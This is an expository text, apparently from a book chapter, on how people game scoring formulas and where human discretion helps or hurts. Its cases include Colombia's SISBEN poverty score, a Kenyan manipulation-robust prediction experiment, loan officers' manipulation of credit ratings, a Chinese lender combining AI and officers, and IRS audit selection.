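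Across the country, Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same place and month. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with half of the people in the 1993 national survey, and 91 percent were interviewed after 1997. The count leaves out anyone whose answers an official changed individually, and it may include some families who really were alike. The cost gives a better idea of the overall scale. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites the 2011 article for a cost equal to 7 percent of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

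The size of the jump at 47 also misses some of the cheating. The 45,000 people with a score of 31 add nothing to it, because they are 16 points below the cut-off. A check only for bunching at the cut-off would not have detected an official who gave every favoured family a score of 31.

These officials had the local knowledge that is supposed to make human judges valuable, and many seem to have used their position to win votes. Supporters of human discretion could reply that some may have been correcting errors. A clerk who knows that the formula has missed a destitute family makes the decision fairer by changing an answer. But such corrections would not explain why the jump was larger where the last mayoral race had been close, or why thousands of families in different neighbourhoods had identical answers.

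SISBEN did not directly test human discretion, because officials had no authority to override a score. They could influence the decision only by choosing when to interview people or by falsifying the data. Nobody compared the results with those of a system in which mayors openly chose who received health insurance. Those mayors would have had the same reasons to favour their voters, and there would have been no cut-off or formula to expose it. The fixed score did not stop the cheating, but it allowed two economists to detect it from the records years later.

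The first SISBEN ended in 2003. Camacho and Conover cite Bottia and colleagues (2008), who documented that individuals manipulated the second version too. A central office could automate most of the checks that exposed the first version's problems. It could recalculate every score, reject impossible values, and flag repeated answers or an implausible number of interviews in one day. Someone would still have to visit the families concerned, and that person should not work for the mayor.

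### The Kenyan phone experiment

Some customers of Kenya's digital lenders game the lending decisions. The lenders offer small loans through an app and decide whom to lend to partly by how applicants use their phones. About 27 percent of Kenyan adults owed money on such a loan around the time of the experiment in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025). The paper mentions a press report about a swindler who spent several months studying one lender's decisions with 30 SIM cards, then took 30,000 dollars in a day and disappeared.

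Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that paid people according to what it predicted about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, who answered a survey about their income and other characteristics and took a test of non-verbal reasoning. The app then recorded more than 1,000 measures of how they used their phones, such as the number of calls and texts, the battery level and the apps they opened. Each Wednesday it offered a new challenge, and participants received their earnings by mobile money a week later.

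In some weeks participants earned the same amount however they used their phones, so the researchers could observe their usual behaviour. In other weeks the app rewarded a single behaviour at a randomly chosen rate. One challenge paid 12 Kenyan shillings, about 12 US cents, for every incoming call, up to a total of 250 shillings. A few challenges deducted money for each call or text. The researchers used both kinds of week to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

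In the last weeks, the researchers tested complete prediction rules. A typical message offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about 10 dollars, if the app predicted from their phone use that they were high earners. Other challenges rewarded people for appearing intelligent, married or good with technology. The researchers randomly chose whether each participant faced an ordinary rule or a strategy-robust one, and whether the app disclosed it. Participants who saw the rule got a short explanation in words and a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts. Each rule used at most three behaviours, to keep it simple enough for a small screen.

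The predictions were about facts the researchers had already recorded. Extra calls did not make anyone richer or more intelligent, so changing behavior in response to a challenge was gaming rather than improvement.

### Estimating what each behaviour costs to change

Björkegren and colleagues assume that small changes are easy and that each further change is harder than the last. If someone changes a behaviour by d units, the cost to them is ½ × c × d², where c measures how hard that behaviour is to change. When the app pays b for each unit, people keep going until one more unit costs as much as it earns. This happens at

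change in behaviour = b ÷ c

Because the researchers chose b at random, they could estimate c from how much behaviour changed in response. Their estimates, measured in cents, were 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls. At these values, a reward of one cent per text or call would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls. Incoming calls were harder to change than outgoing ones. Complicated measures, such as the day-to-day variation in a person's texting, were harder to change than simple counts.

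People also differed in how easily they could game. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Those who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 9 percent easier on average, but most of the variation was unrelated to anything the researchers had measured.

The assumption about costs held up fairly well, since behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, though people reacted less to penalties. The estimates for particular behaviours were less certain. Estimated without the model, one extra cent per text led to about 25 more texts, with a standard error of 16. Paying for one behaviour could also change another. Participants who earned money for missed incoming calls sent more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring them. Most of these side effects were too uncertain, so the researchers left them out of the rules.

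### Putting the costs into the formula

An ordinary prediction rule chooses the weights that best fit people's usual behaviour. To find the strategy-robust rule, the computer tries different sets of weights and for each one works out

expected behaviour = usual behaviour + gaming ability × weight ÷ c

It then calculates the payment each person would get under the rule for this behaviour and compares it with the amount they ought to get. The final rule uses the weights with the smallest average squared error.

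As in Frankel and Kartik's model of the lender, the damage comes from differences in gaming ability. Gaming one behaviour raises a person's payment by gaming ability × weight² ÷ c, so halving the weight removes three quarters of the extra payment. The robust rule therefore tends to reduce the weights on behaviours that are easy to change, without necessarily dropping them. The rules for predicting income show the effect:

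| Behaviour | Difficulty of changing it (c) | Ordinary weight, in cents | Robust weight, in cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

Both rules pay people more for making calls and less for sending texts, because high earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on sent texts by almost three quarters. With these costs, a typical participant could add about 5 cents to her payment by gaming the ordinary rule and about 1 cent by gaming the robust one. The average payment was more than 3 dollars, so neither income rule gave most people much reason to game. Some of the other challenges were much easier to exploit.

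### Results with and without disclosure

The table below shows the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, for eight predicted characteristics combined. The gap is measured as the square root of the average squared error.

| | Ordinary rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden from participants | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed to participants | $4.64 | $4.13 |

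Disclosing the ordinary rule increased its error by 23 percent. The disclosed robust rule had an error only 9.3 percent higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule, so switching to it removed 59 percent of the increase. This figure has a standard error of nearly 19 percentage points, so the true share could be much smaller or larger. The difference between the two disclosed rules is statistically significant (p = 0.021), but the difference between the two hidden ones is not. For income alone, the disclosed robust rule also had the smaller error, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

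When the rule was hidden, about 61 percent of the estimated changes in participants' behaviour went against what the rule rewarded. When participants could see the rule, 75 percent of the changes went in the rewarded direction, though few were statistically significant individually. On these results alone, a lender would do better to keep its rule secret, since even the robust rule made larger errors once people knew it. But the experiment gives little evidence of how long secrecy would protect a real lender, because participants had just a week to work out each hidden rule, while the swindler with the SIM cards took several months.

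There are other reasons for caution. Phone use was a poor guide to the characteristics in question, and the behaviours the researchers analysed explained less than 3 percent of the variation in income or test results. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain in their online appendix that they chose what to predict partly by looking for cases where the ordinary and robust rules differed enough, a criterion that was not in their original plan. They acknowledge that it favours outcomes for which gaming matters more than usual, so the average benefit of a robust rule is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. On the other hand, they had to use preliminary cost estimates during the experiment, and they calculate that the typical robust rule achieved only 90 percent of the improvement their final method would have predicted.

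The main result has changed little since 2020, when Björkegren and colleagues reported the same 23 percent loss for the ordinary rule and a loss of about 8 percent for the robust one. The title described the method as "manipulation-proof" in 2020 and as "manipulation-robust" in 2025. The newer term is better because the rule still loses accuracy when people can see it.

Björkegren and colleagues also used their cost estimates to simulate two common alternatives. The first removes the behaviours that are easiest to change. This makes a rule harder to game but discards useful information, and it can leave no behaviour that predicts well enough to use. The second keeps retraining an ordinary rule on the latest data. This came close to the robust rule's performance after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than the original rule had done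 before any retraining. The adaptive lender in the previous section settled on a stable weight after a few updates, but a retrained rule that can use several behaviours may keep shifting between them as people game each in turn.

Human judgement was useful in one part of the method. Running weeks of paid challenges is expensive, so the researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to each reward. Most were online workers in the United States, and 13 were specialists in fields such as development economics or machine learning. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. In a simulation of the disclosed income rule, a robust rule based on these guesses still achieved about four fifths of the improvement gained from the measured costs. For intelligence, the guesses made almost no difference. People who understand how others might game a score can therefore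 help design it, even if they take no part in individual decisions.

### Why the Kenyan method would not have fixed SISBEN

In Kenya, people began gaming the score less than a week after they learned the formula, and in Colombia the bunching appeared within about a year. The Kenyan method could not have repaired the Colombian score by itself, because it depends on some features being harder to change than others. Replacing a cement floor with a dirt one would be a lot of trouble for a family, but an official with access to the records could change any answer, including the one about the floor, with almost no effort, so a robust rule would have no safer features to use.

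The Kenyan app avoided this problem by collecting data directly from people's phones. Similarly, a poverty score could use records that the mayor's staff cannot edit, or an independent team could repeat some of the interviews. Neither measure requires anyone to overrule the score.

SISBEN also differed from the Kenyan system in having a cut-off score, above which families got no subsidy. One false answer could therefore win the whole insurance subsidy for a family with a score of 50, but it would not help a family with a score of 60. In Kenya the payment rose gradually, and each extra call or text changed it only slightly. If a government reduced its subsidy gradually as scores rose, a single false answer would be worth less. The change would also give some help to families who now get none, and less to some who now get the full subsidy.

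The Kenyan study did not include a human judge, such as a loan officer who estimated participants' incomes from the same phone records or by meeting them. The experiment shows that a formula designed to account for gaming can do better than one that ignores it. It did not test whether an experienced person would have done better than both, or how easily the participants could have fooled that person.

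## Credit scores and loan officers

Lenders have made decisions with scores alone, with loan officers, and with both together, so lending allows some comparisons that were not possible in Colombia and Kenya. Borrowers, loan officers and lenders can all game these decisions. A loan officer can alter the details he enters, and a lender that sells its loans can choose ones that look safer to the buyer than they are.

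### Borrowers who rented a credit history

American card companies let a customer add someone else to an account as an authorised user, who can spend on the card but does not owe the debt. The account's history then usually appears in that person's credit record. The FICO score, the most widely used credit score in the US, is higher for people with a long record of paying on time, so a newcomer could quickly raise their score by joining an old account in good standing. Spouses and parents had long helped family members in this way. Then brokers began selling strangers a place on other people's accounts, a practice known as piggybacking, which raised the buyers' scores without making them any more likely to repay.

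In 2007 FICO announced that its next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. This would have ended piggybacking, but it would also have erased the histories of people who really shared an account. US rules against lending discrimination require lenders that use credit history to consider accounts that spouses share, and the records generally did not show which authorised users were spouses. In 2008 FICO partly reversed its decision. FICO 08 would count the accounts, but with a proprietary method meant to reduce the benefit of buying a place on one.

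In *Credit Where None Is Due?* (2010), the Federal Reserve economists Brevoort, Avery and Canner used a sample of credit records to estimate how much piggybacking could change credit scores. They found that it could raise scores materially, especially for people with few accounts or short histories. The estimate does not show how many people bought a place on a cardholder's account or how often the buyers defaulted, so the cost to lenders remains unknown. A loan officer could ask an applicant how he knows the cardholder, but if card companies recorded and checked the relationship, the same information could be used in the score.

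Another tactic is to remove bad entries from a credit record. US law requires credit bureaus, the companies that keep these records, to block a debt resulting from identity theft within four business days of receiving the victim's report and proof of identity. A borrower who took out a loan himself can falsely report it as identity theft so that his missed payments stop counting against him. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, accused a credit repair business of filing false reports for its customers, though one case does not show how common the tactic is. A bureau can reverse a block if it finds that the report was false, but a mistaken reversal leaves a real victim with a thief's debt on her record.

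Knowing more about a score can also lead people to behave better. Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2021), in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, ran an experiment with more than 400,000 student loan borrowers. The lender sent a randomly chosen group messages saying they could look up their FICO scores. This group made fewer late payments and their scores rose, though the average changes were small. A survey also found them less likely to overestimate their scores. Lenders want borrowers to pay on time, so the change in payments was improvement, not gaming. However, the experiment tested the effect of seeing a score, not of learning the formula behind it.

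### Lenders that stopped asking questions

A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults. If it sells the loan to investors, most of that risk passes to them. Packaging loans and selling them to investors is called securitisation. The share of new American subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) that lenders securitised grew from about 30 percent in 1997 to almost 85 percent in 2006.

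Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argue in *The failure of models that predict failure* that this growth changed which borrowers got loans. Investors saw what lenders reported, such as the borrower's credit score and the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the home's value). They did not see what a careful lender might learn in an interview, such as that the borrower was about to lose her job or that the appraiser had exaggerated the home's value. Since investors could not pay more for checks they could not verify, a lender that planned to sell the loan had little reason to make them.

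Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and want the same size of loan for similar homes. Twenty of them have insecure jobs, and half of these will default, compared with 5 percent of the other 80. A lender that interviews everyone and refuses the 20 with insecure jobs has 4 defaults among 80 loans, or 5 percent. If it stops interviewing and approves everyone, it has 14 defaults among 100 loans. A statistical model fitted to the earlier loans would still predict 5 percent, which would be too low even though no borrower had changed anything on the form.

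The evidence comes from a database that covered over 90 percent of securitised subprime loans. In an earlier draft, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) measured how much of the variation in interest rates the credit score and the loan-to-value ratio explained. In 1997 these two measures explained about 3 percent, which suggests that lenders were also using other information, but by 2006 they explained almost 50 percent. Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, and this happened faster among borrowers with low scores, for whom an interview should matter most.

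Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and used it to predict defaults on later loans. The model predicted too few defaults, and the error grew as securitisation spread. The errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores, high loan-to-value ratios or little documentation of their income and assets. As a check, they fitted a model to some of the early loans with little documentation. Its average error in predicting defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000, when securitisation was still less common, was about zero.

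Falling house prices probably explain part of the failure, but the model already predicted too few defaults on loans from 2001 to 2004, when prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues allowed for changes in house prices and kept refitting the model to newer loans, about half of the error remained. In a study by An and colleagues (2012), cited in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020), a model fitted to subprime loans from 2003 also underpredicted defaults on loans from 2006, by roughly 40 percent.

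Kiefer and Mayock doubt that securitisation is the whole explanation. They tested default models on millions of mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016. Both a standard statistical model and machine learning methods quickly became inaccurate when applied to loans from other years. This also happened after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They attribute the failures to changes in the economy, which alter how well facts recorded at the start of a loan predict later causes of default, such as job loss. Models can therefore fail without securitisation, but securitisation may still have done harm in the earlier period. The concentration of errors among borrowers with little documentation still supports Rajan and colleagues, though these borrowers may also have been more vulnerable to a downturn.

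Neither study observed gaming directly. Soft information is by nature unrecorded, so Rajan and colleagues inferred from interest rates and defaults that lenders had neglected it. If they are right, the lenders did something close to gaming the investors' models, because they chose loans that looked good on the reported facts and ignored the rest. The lenders' staff were free to use their judgement throughout this period, but they were no longer paid to find out more.

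### Officers who kept trying until the score passed

A bank might respond by taking judgement away from its staff and relying on hard information alone. One large European bank did this for its consumer loans. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies 242,011 applications the bank received between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the customer's details, and a computer gave a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system automatically rejected any application rated worse than the cut-off. The officer could not overrule the system or add a personal opinion, but could change the details and ask for a new rating.

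The officers had good reason to do so. They could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their fixed salary, and it depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. An officer's average fee for a completed loan was about 20 times what he gained from improving a rating by one grade, so getting an application past the cut-off mattered far more to him than improving its rating further. The bank also ranked its officers against each other at least once a week.

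The official records kept only the last set of details for each application. But one risk management system stored every attempt, which most officers did not know. One application from May 2009, for a loan of 4,000 euros, went like this:

| Attempt | What the officer entered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monthly income of €1,900, debts of €23,000 | Rating of 12, automatic rejection |
| 2 | Income raised to €1,950, debts cut to €10,000 | Rating of 11, just good enough |
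| 3 | Debts changed to €19,000 | Worse than the cut-off again |
| 4 | Debts changed back to €10,000 | The officer completes the loan |

The third attempt suggests that the true debts were about 19,000 euros, and that the officer went back to 10,000 only when that figure failed. Without that attempt, he might have been correcting a mistake when he first lowered the debts.

To find out whether this was common, Berg and colleagues used a change in the bank's policy. On 1 January 2009, worried about the economy, the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' targets as they were. Officers then made an average of 0.83 more attempts on applications with a first rating of 12, which had previously passed but now failed. They made fewer attempts on most applications with ratings of 15 or worse, which had become harder to get past the cut-off, and little changed for those with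 ratings of 11 or better. If officers had only been correcting typing errors, there would be no reason for the number of attempts to change with the cut-off.

When the first attempt failed, the final rating was on average 0.6 grades better than the first, but it hardly changed when the first attempt passed. The improvement came from the part of the rating that covered income, costs, assets and debts, not from the parts based on outside credit records or the customer's account with the bank.

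Berg and colleagues used defaults to tell manipulation from honest correction. A corrected application should be as safe as any other with the same final rating, while a manipulated one should be riskier. The table shows the share of loans that defaulted within 12 months:

| Loans | One or two attempts | More than two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All loans before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Rated 14, the cut-off before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
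| All loans from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Rated 11, the cut-off from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

The gap was large only at the cut-off. Among loans rated two grades better, the difference was about half a percentage point before the change and close to zero afterwards. Defaults were also more common when officers made their changes quickly, or when they reduced the customer's costs or debts. Leaving out a debt is easier than inventing income, which needs a supporting document. The first rating predicted default, and the improvement between the first and last attempts added no useful information.

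Taken together, this evidence is hard to explain unless some officers lied, though it does not prove that any particular officer did. The published article, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), reports that manipulation was widespread and that officers with poor sales manipulated more towards the end of the year. It estimates that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity, its profit relative to its shareholders' money, by 1.5 percentage points.

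As in Colombia, insiders gamed the formula by changing the answers, and records they could not alter exposed them. The bank checked documents at random after making loans, but its risk managers rarely used the system that stored every attempt. With it, they could have flagged any application that passed only after several quick changes to the debts entered for the customer. Records that staff could not edit also seem to have reduced gaming. Officers made fewer attempts for existing customers, because much of those customers' ratings came from their account activity.

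### Volume pay where officers had discretion

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied an experiment with similar pay at one of the largest US commercial banks, where loan officers could use their own judgement. The study covered more than 30,000 applications for small business loans. Officers interviewed applicants, gave each one a risk rating and could adjust it for factors the formula missed. They then decided on the loan with the branch manager.

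Until 2005 the officers received a fixed salary. The bank then moved about half of those in its New England division to 80 percent of their old salary plus a bonus. Half of the bonus score depended on the value of the loans they made, a quarter on the number of loans and a quarter on how quickly they decided. Management hoped the bonus would encourage officers to find new customers.

The bank had two personnel computer systems left over from a merger, and it applied the new scheme to everyone on one of them rather than choosing officers at random. But officers could not switch systems, and the two groups' applications and loans had not differed significantly in the year before. Agarwal and Ben-David could therefore compare how each group's lending changed.

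Officers with the bonus made 31 percent more loans, and their loans were 15 percent larger. The increase came from approving people they would previously have refused, since they attracted neither more applications nor better ones. The default rate rose by 24 percent, which, combined with the extra lending, implies about 60 percent more loans in default. These results come from a 2017 revision. In the original version, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) put the rise in the default rate at 28 percent and estimated that about 10 percent of the loans made under the bonus scheme were likely to lose money.

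The new loans looked as safe on paper as the old ones. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that officers approved applicants with good records and ignored warning signs that the records did not show. This evidence is also indirect, because they inferred those signs from the unexpected defaults and did not observe them. Credit scores also stopped predicting default among loans made under the bonus scheme. A more detailed model still predicted default for loans of the usual size, but not for unusually large ones.

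The two banks gave their officers very different powers, but in both the officers earned more by lending more and lost nothing directly when a borrower defaulted, though the American bank excluded officers from the bonus if reviewers found too many of their approvals unsatisfactory. Officers who could not overrule the formula changed what went into it, while those with discretion could approve the loan without falsifying anything. Experience did not prevent either problem. Officers who had used the European bank's scoring system most in recent months made loans that defaulted more often, and at the American bank poor loans were more common among long-serving officers.

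The studies cannot show which bank's arrangement was better, because neither tested a formula against discretion with the same pay and customers. Berg and colleagues compared loans under one pay scheme, while Agarwal and Ben-David compared two pay schemes at a bank that allowed discretion throughout. The studies do show that banks need to deal with incentives whether they use a formula or discretion. Berg and colleagues recommend that banks either avoid pay that rewards misreporting or set up reliable ways to detect it.

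A second person can provide part of such a check. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, studied small business lending where separate credit officers had to approve the ratings loan officers proposed. The loan officers responded by inflating their proposed ratings, which the credit officers expected and partly reversed. Like the adaptive lender in Frankel and Kartik's model, the credit officers reduced the effect of the inflation without stopping it.

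### A Chinese lender that brought people back

At a lender in Zhejiang, in eastern China, loan officers decided on small-business loans from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system decided without them from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the final decision. The company brought loan officers back because Chinese regulators had capped interest rates, not because borrowers had gamed the AI. Under the cap, the lender could no longer charge risky customers enough to cover their defaults, and the AI was rejecting too many applications for the business to grow.

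Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, describe a lending system that combines AI with loan officers. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables, including borrowing records and spending data, to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who helped with the application.

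The AI had recommended rejecting 61 percent of the loans that officers approved in the study's 2024 sample. On average, officers lent 162,000 yuan at 14.5 percent interest, while the AI suggested 127,000 yuan at 18.2 percent.

Whether this made the company better off depends on an assumption. Chen and colleagues knew what each loan had earned, but they had to estimate what it would have earned if the officer had followed the AI. For loans that the AI recommended rejecting, their first draft used the interest rate the AI would have charged. In slides from May 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) assumed instead that the company would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

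| | December 2025 draft | May 2026 slides |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit on officers' decisions | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Estimated average profit on the AI's recommendations | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Officers' average contribution, as a share of the amount lent | −0.5% | +0.2% |
| Loans where officers added value | 52% | 57% |

The officers' results are identical in both versions, but the estimate of their contribution changed from a small loss to a small gain. The second assumption is more realistic, since many of the rejected customers might have refused to borrow at the AI's high rates. Liu (2026), who discussed the study at a conference, identified a more serious problem in both versions. Both assume that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's loan would also have defaulted on the AI's terms, even if the officer lent far more. They therefore understate the harm when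 a larger loan causes the default. The study also covers only loans that officers approved, so it cannot show how often they were right to turn someone down.

The differences between loans may be more informative than the average, although Liu warns that the same problems could distort them. In the 2026 results, officers contributed about 0.5 percentage points more when their notes mentioned that the borrower's family would help repay, and about 0.4 points more when the notes explained a lawsuit or an unusual cash movement. They contributed about 1 point less when they came from the same place as the borrower, and 0.7 points less when they were behind their colleagues in loans approved. The company showed everyone's progress on a large screen.

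In July 2024 the company began to judge officers equally on how many loans they approved and how many of their recent loans had defaulted. The loss associated with a shared home town fell from about 1.6 to 0.3 points, and the gain from information about family support rose from 0.2 to 0.8 points. But pressure from colleagues did more harm than before, and officers now did worse at the busiest hours of the day. Because this was a comparison of two half-years and not an experiment, other changes at the company may explain part of the difference. The results still suggest that officers use what they know more carefully when defaults count in their evaluation, which the European and American studies did not test.

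Chen and colleagues did not measure gaming by borrowers. They do not report whether applicants had learned what the AI looked for, whether officers caught any who had, or whether applicants misled the officers. An officer who favours someone from the same home town could be gaming the system from the inside or making an honest error of judgement. A promise that a son will help with the payments seems to have been informative on average in 2024, but it is easy to make and might become less informative if borrowers learned that it helped.

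Some of the value of these meetings may not depend on letting the officer decide, because the lender could code the officers' notes, as the researchers did, and add them to the AI's inputs. Other studies of lending disagree about discretion. Chen and colleagues cite Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), who found that machines made better car-loan decisions than people, partly because of the people's incentives. They also cite a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) on credit that suppliers give to business customers. In that experiment, giving lenders more freedom to depart from a machine's recommendation was associated with a greater reduction in credit risk.

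### What European lenders may keep secret

Lenders in the European Union can no longer rely on secrecy as completely as some did. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian dispute (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit information firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked for the reasons, the firm argued that its method was a trade secret.

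The Court held that EU data protection law entitles someone in her position to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If a firm claims some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot exempt all trade secrets from disclosure.

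A lender can therefore still keep its full formula from the public, but it cannot use the risk of gaming as a reason to explain nothing. The kind of explanation the Court suggested could also help applicants game the score. An applicant who is told that a savings account would have been enough can open one with a borrowed deposit, whereas one who is told that she would have passed with two fewer missed payments can raise her score only by paying on time. Applicants can also compare explanations, which should help them work out a secret rule faster than approvals and refusals alone would. The ruling thus makes it more important to use features that are hard to fake.

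It may also affect how lenders use loan officers, because the right to this explanation applies to automated decisions. Having an employee sign off each result does not necessarily exempt a lender. In 2023 the same court ruled, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. But the rule might not apply where officers depart from the recommendation as often as those in Zhejiang. European lenders could then have a legal reason to keep loan officers even if the officers are no better than the score at spotting gaming.

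## Tax audit selection with a secret formula and a published one

European lenders must now explain some of their automated decisions, but tax authorities have more freedom to keep their methods secret. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used a secret formula nationwide since 1971 to rank returns for audit. In 1998 Italy instead gave small businesses free software that showed how much revenue they had to declare to reduce their risk of an audit.

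### How the IRS builds its score

The IRS calls its formula the Discriminant Function, or DIF. A high DIF score means an audit is likely to change the tax owed significantly. Section 6103 of the US tax code allows the agency to withhold its standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

The weights are secret, but the general method is not. As Hiniker, in *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS*, explains, the agency started with returns it had already audited thoroughly. It compared those where the audit changed the tax substantially with those where it changed little or nothing. Each line of a new return then earned points:

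points = weight × share of the first group reporting that amount ÷ share of the second group reporting it

In Hiniker's invented example, 20 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second reported between $201 and $225 on one line. With a weight of 2, an amount in that range scores 5 points. An amount between $376 and $450 was more common in the second group, so it scores only 0.8 points. The computer adds up the points for all the lines in the formula. Each class of taxpayer, defined mainly by income and type of business, has its own formula.

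Three mathematicians from the National Bureau of Standards, Hoffman, Joel and Pearl, reviewed the system at the IRS's request. In *Resource Requirements and Allocations in IRS' Audit Division* (1979), they report that the IRS began with about 200 items from the return and kept at most 25. An outside contractor also built formulas by a different method, and the IRS used whichever worked better for each class. Hoffman and colleagues thought this switching would make it harder for outsiders to "break the code". But the contractor had not fully documented its method even for the IRS, because it considered the details proprietary.

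The IRS fits DIF to audits of randomly chosen returns. If it used only the returns that DIF had selected, it would learn little about people with low scores, including any who had learned to keep their scores low. Random audits can catch these people and show which answers are now associated with unpaid tax. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that random audits may also deter cheating, but they did not measure this.

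Random audits take up a lot of staff time and bring in relatively little tax. *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation at the Strategic Level* (2019), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, covers audits of individuals by revenue agents, who handle the more complex returns. In the 2016 fiscal year, random audits took up 22 percent of the agents' auditing time. They led to an average of $6,882 in extra tax per return, compared with $33,771 for a group of audits selected mostly by DIF. Agents were still finishing random audits of 2012 returns in 2016, so a new trick could work for several years before the IRS adjusted the formula.

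Outsiders have tried to work out how the secret DIF formula scores returns. The statistician Amir Aczel gave advice based on such an attempt in his 1995 book, *How to Beat the IRS at Its Own Game*. Such advice is hard to test without the formula. A reader who follows it and isn't audited learns very little, because the IRS audited only 1 to 2 percent of returns in the 1980s anyway. An accountant with thousands of clients would have a better chance of spotting a pattern.

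### What the human screeners add

Experienced examiners, known as classifiers, screen returns before an audit, starting with the highest DIF scores. They reject returns that do not seem worth auditing and mark the items to check on the rest. Managers and agents can also drop a return before anyone contacts the taxpayer.

Classifiers can use information that the formula lacks. Hoffman and colleagues point out that two returns may contain identical figures, while only one has documents attached that explain a suspicious deduction. A classifier who reads these documents can spare an honest taxpayer an audit. But she works from a list ranked by the formula, so she is unlikely to see the return of someone who has lowered his score. Screening the top of the DIF list will not catch him, though other IRS programmes might, such as those that look for unreported income.

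Before the IRS adopted DIF, it compared the formula with human judgement. It took 13,000 returns from an earlier year and used each of several methods, including manual review, to select the 10 percent most in need of an audit. It then audited every return selected by at least one method. DIF was best at finding large changes in tax, though Hiniker does not say by how much. The taxpayers had filed these returns before the IRS used the formula, so they had no reason to game it.

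The test did not show whether DIF and classifiers together worked better than DIF alone. In 1979 the IRS told Hoffman and colleagues that it was studying this by having classifiers screen returns from the random sample before auditing them. Forty years later, IRS researchers told TIGTA that they knew of no analysis of whether staff were dropping the right returns. The IRS does not audit the returns it drops, and it does not record screening decisions by DIF score.

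In 2016 the IRS dropped 30 percent of the returns that DIF had selected for revenue agents. Of the 11,212 dropped returns, 8,151 were dropped because staff had no time to start them, not as a matter of judgement.

### The inspector general's findings

TIGTA compared DIF with the other ways the IRS chose individual returns for revenue agents. The table gives results for the 2016 fiscal year:

| Reason for selection | Audits completed | Audits that changed nothing | Selected returns dropped before audit |
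|---|---|---|---|
| Random research sample | 16,894 | 13% | 1% |
| DIF score | 26,024 | 12% | 30% |
| Signs of unreported income | 9,795 | 11% | 8% |
| Abusive transactions | 2,227 | 5% | 7% |
| High income or wealth | 4,901 | 4% | 7% |
| Offshore accounts | 17,059 | 1% | 9% |
| All methods, including others | 102,918 | 8% | 15% |

The difference between DIF and random selection is much larger in the amounts of extra tax than in the percentages, where DIF appears hardly better. The percentages are misleading because agents examine the randomly chosen returns more thoroughly, so they are more likely to find some small error. The offshore cases are also not a fair comparison, because they included people who had disclosed their accounts voluntarily.

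TIGTA also tested whether audits of returns with higher scores produced more additional tax. It used 40,968 audits of returns filed in 2015, divided each of 11 classes of taxpayer into 20 bands by DIF score, and calculated the average additional tax for each band. The top band had the highest average in only two classes, or four when TIGTA limited the effect of extreme results. TIGTA recommended that the IRS find out why the highest scores did not produce the most additional tax in the other classes.

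The IRS refused. It said it had already updated 10 of the 11 formulas, and objected that TIGTA had looked only at returns with scores in the top 2 or 3 percent. TIGTA replied that these were the returns DIF was supposed to select.

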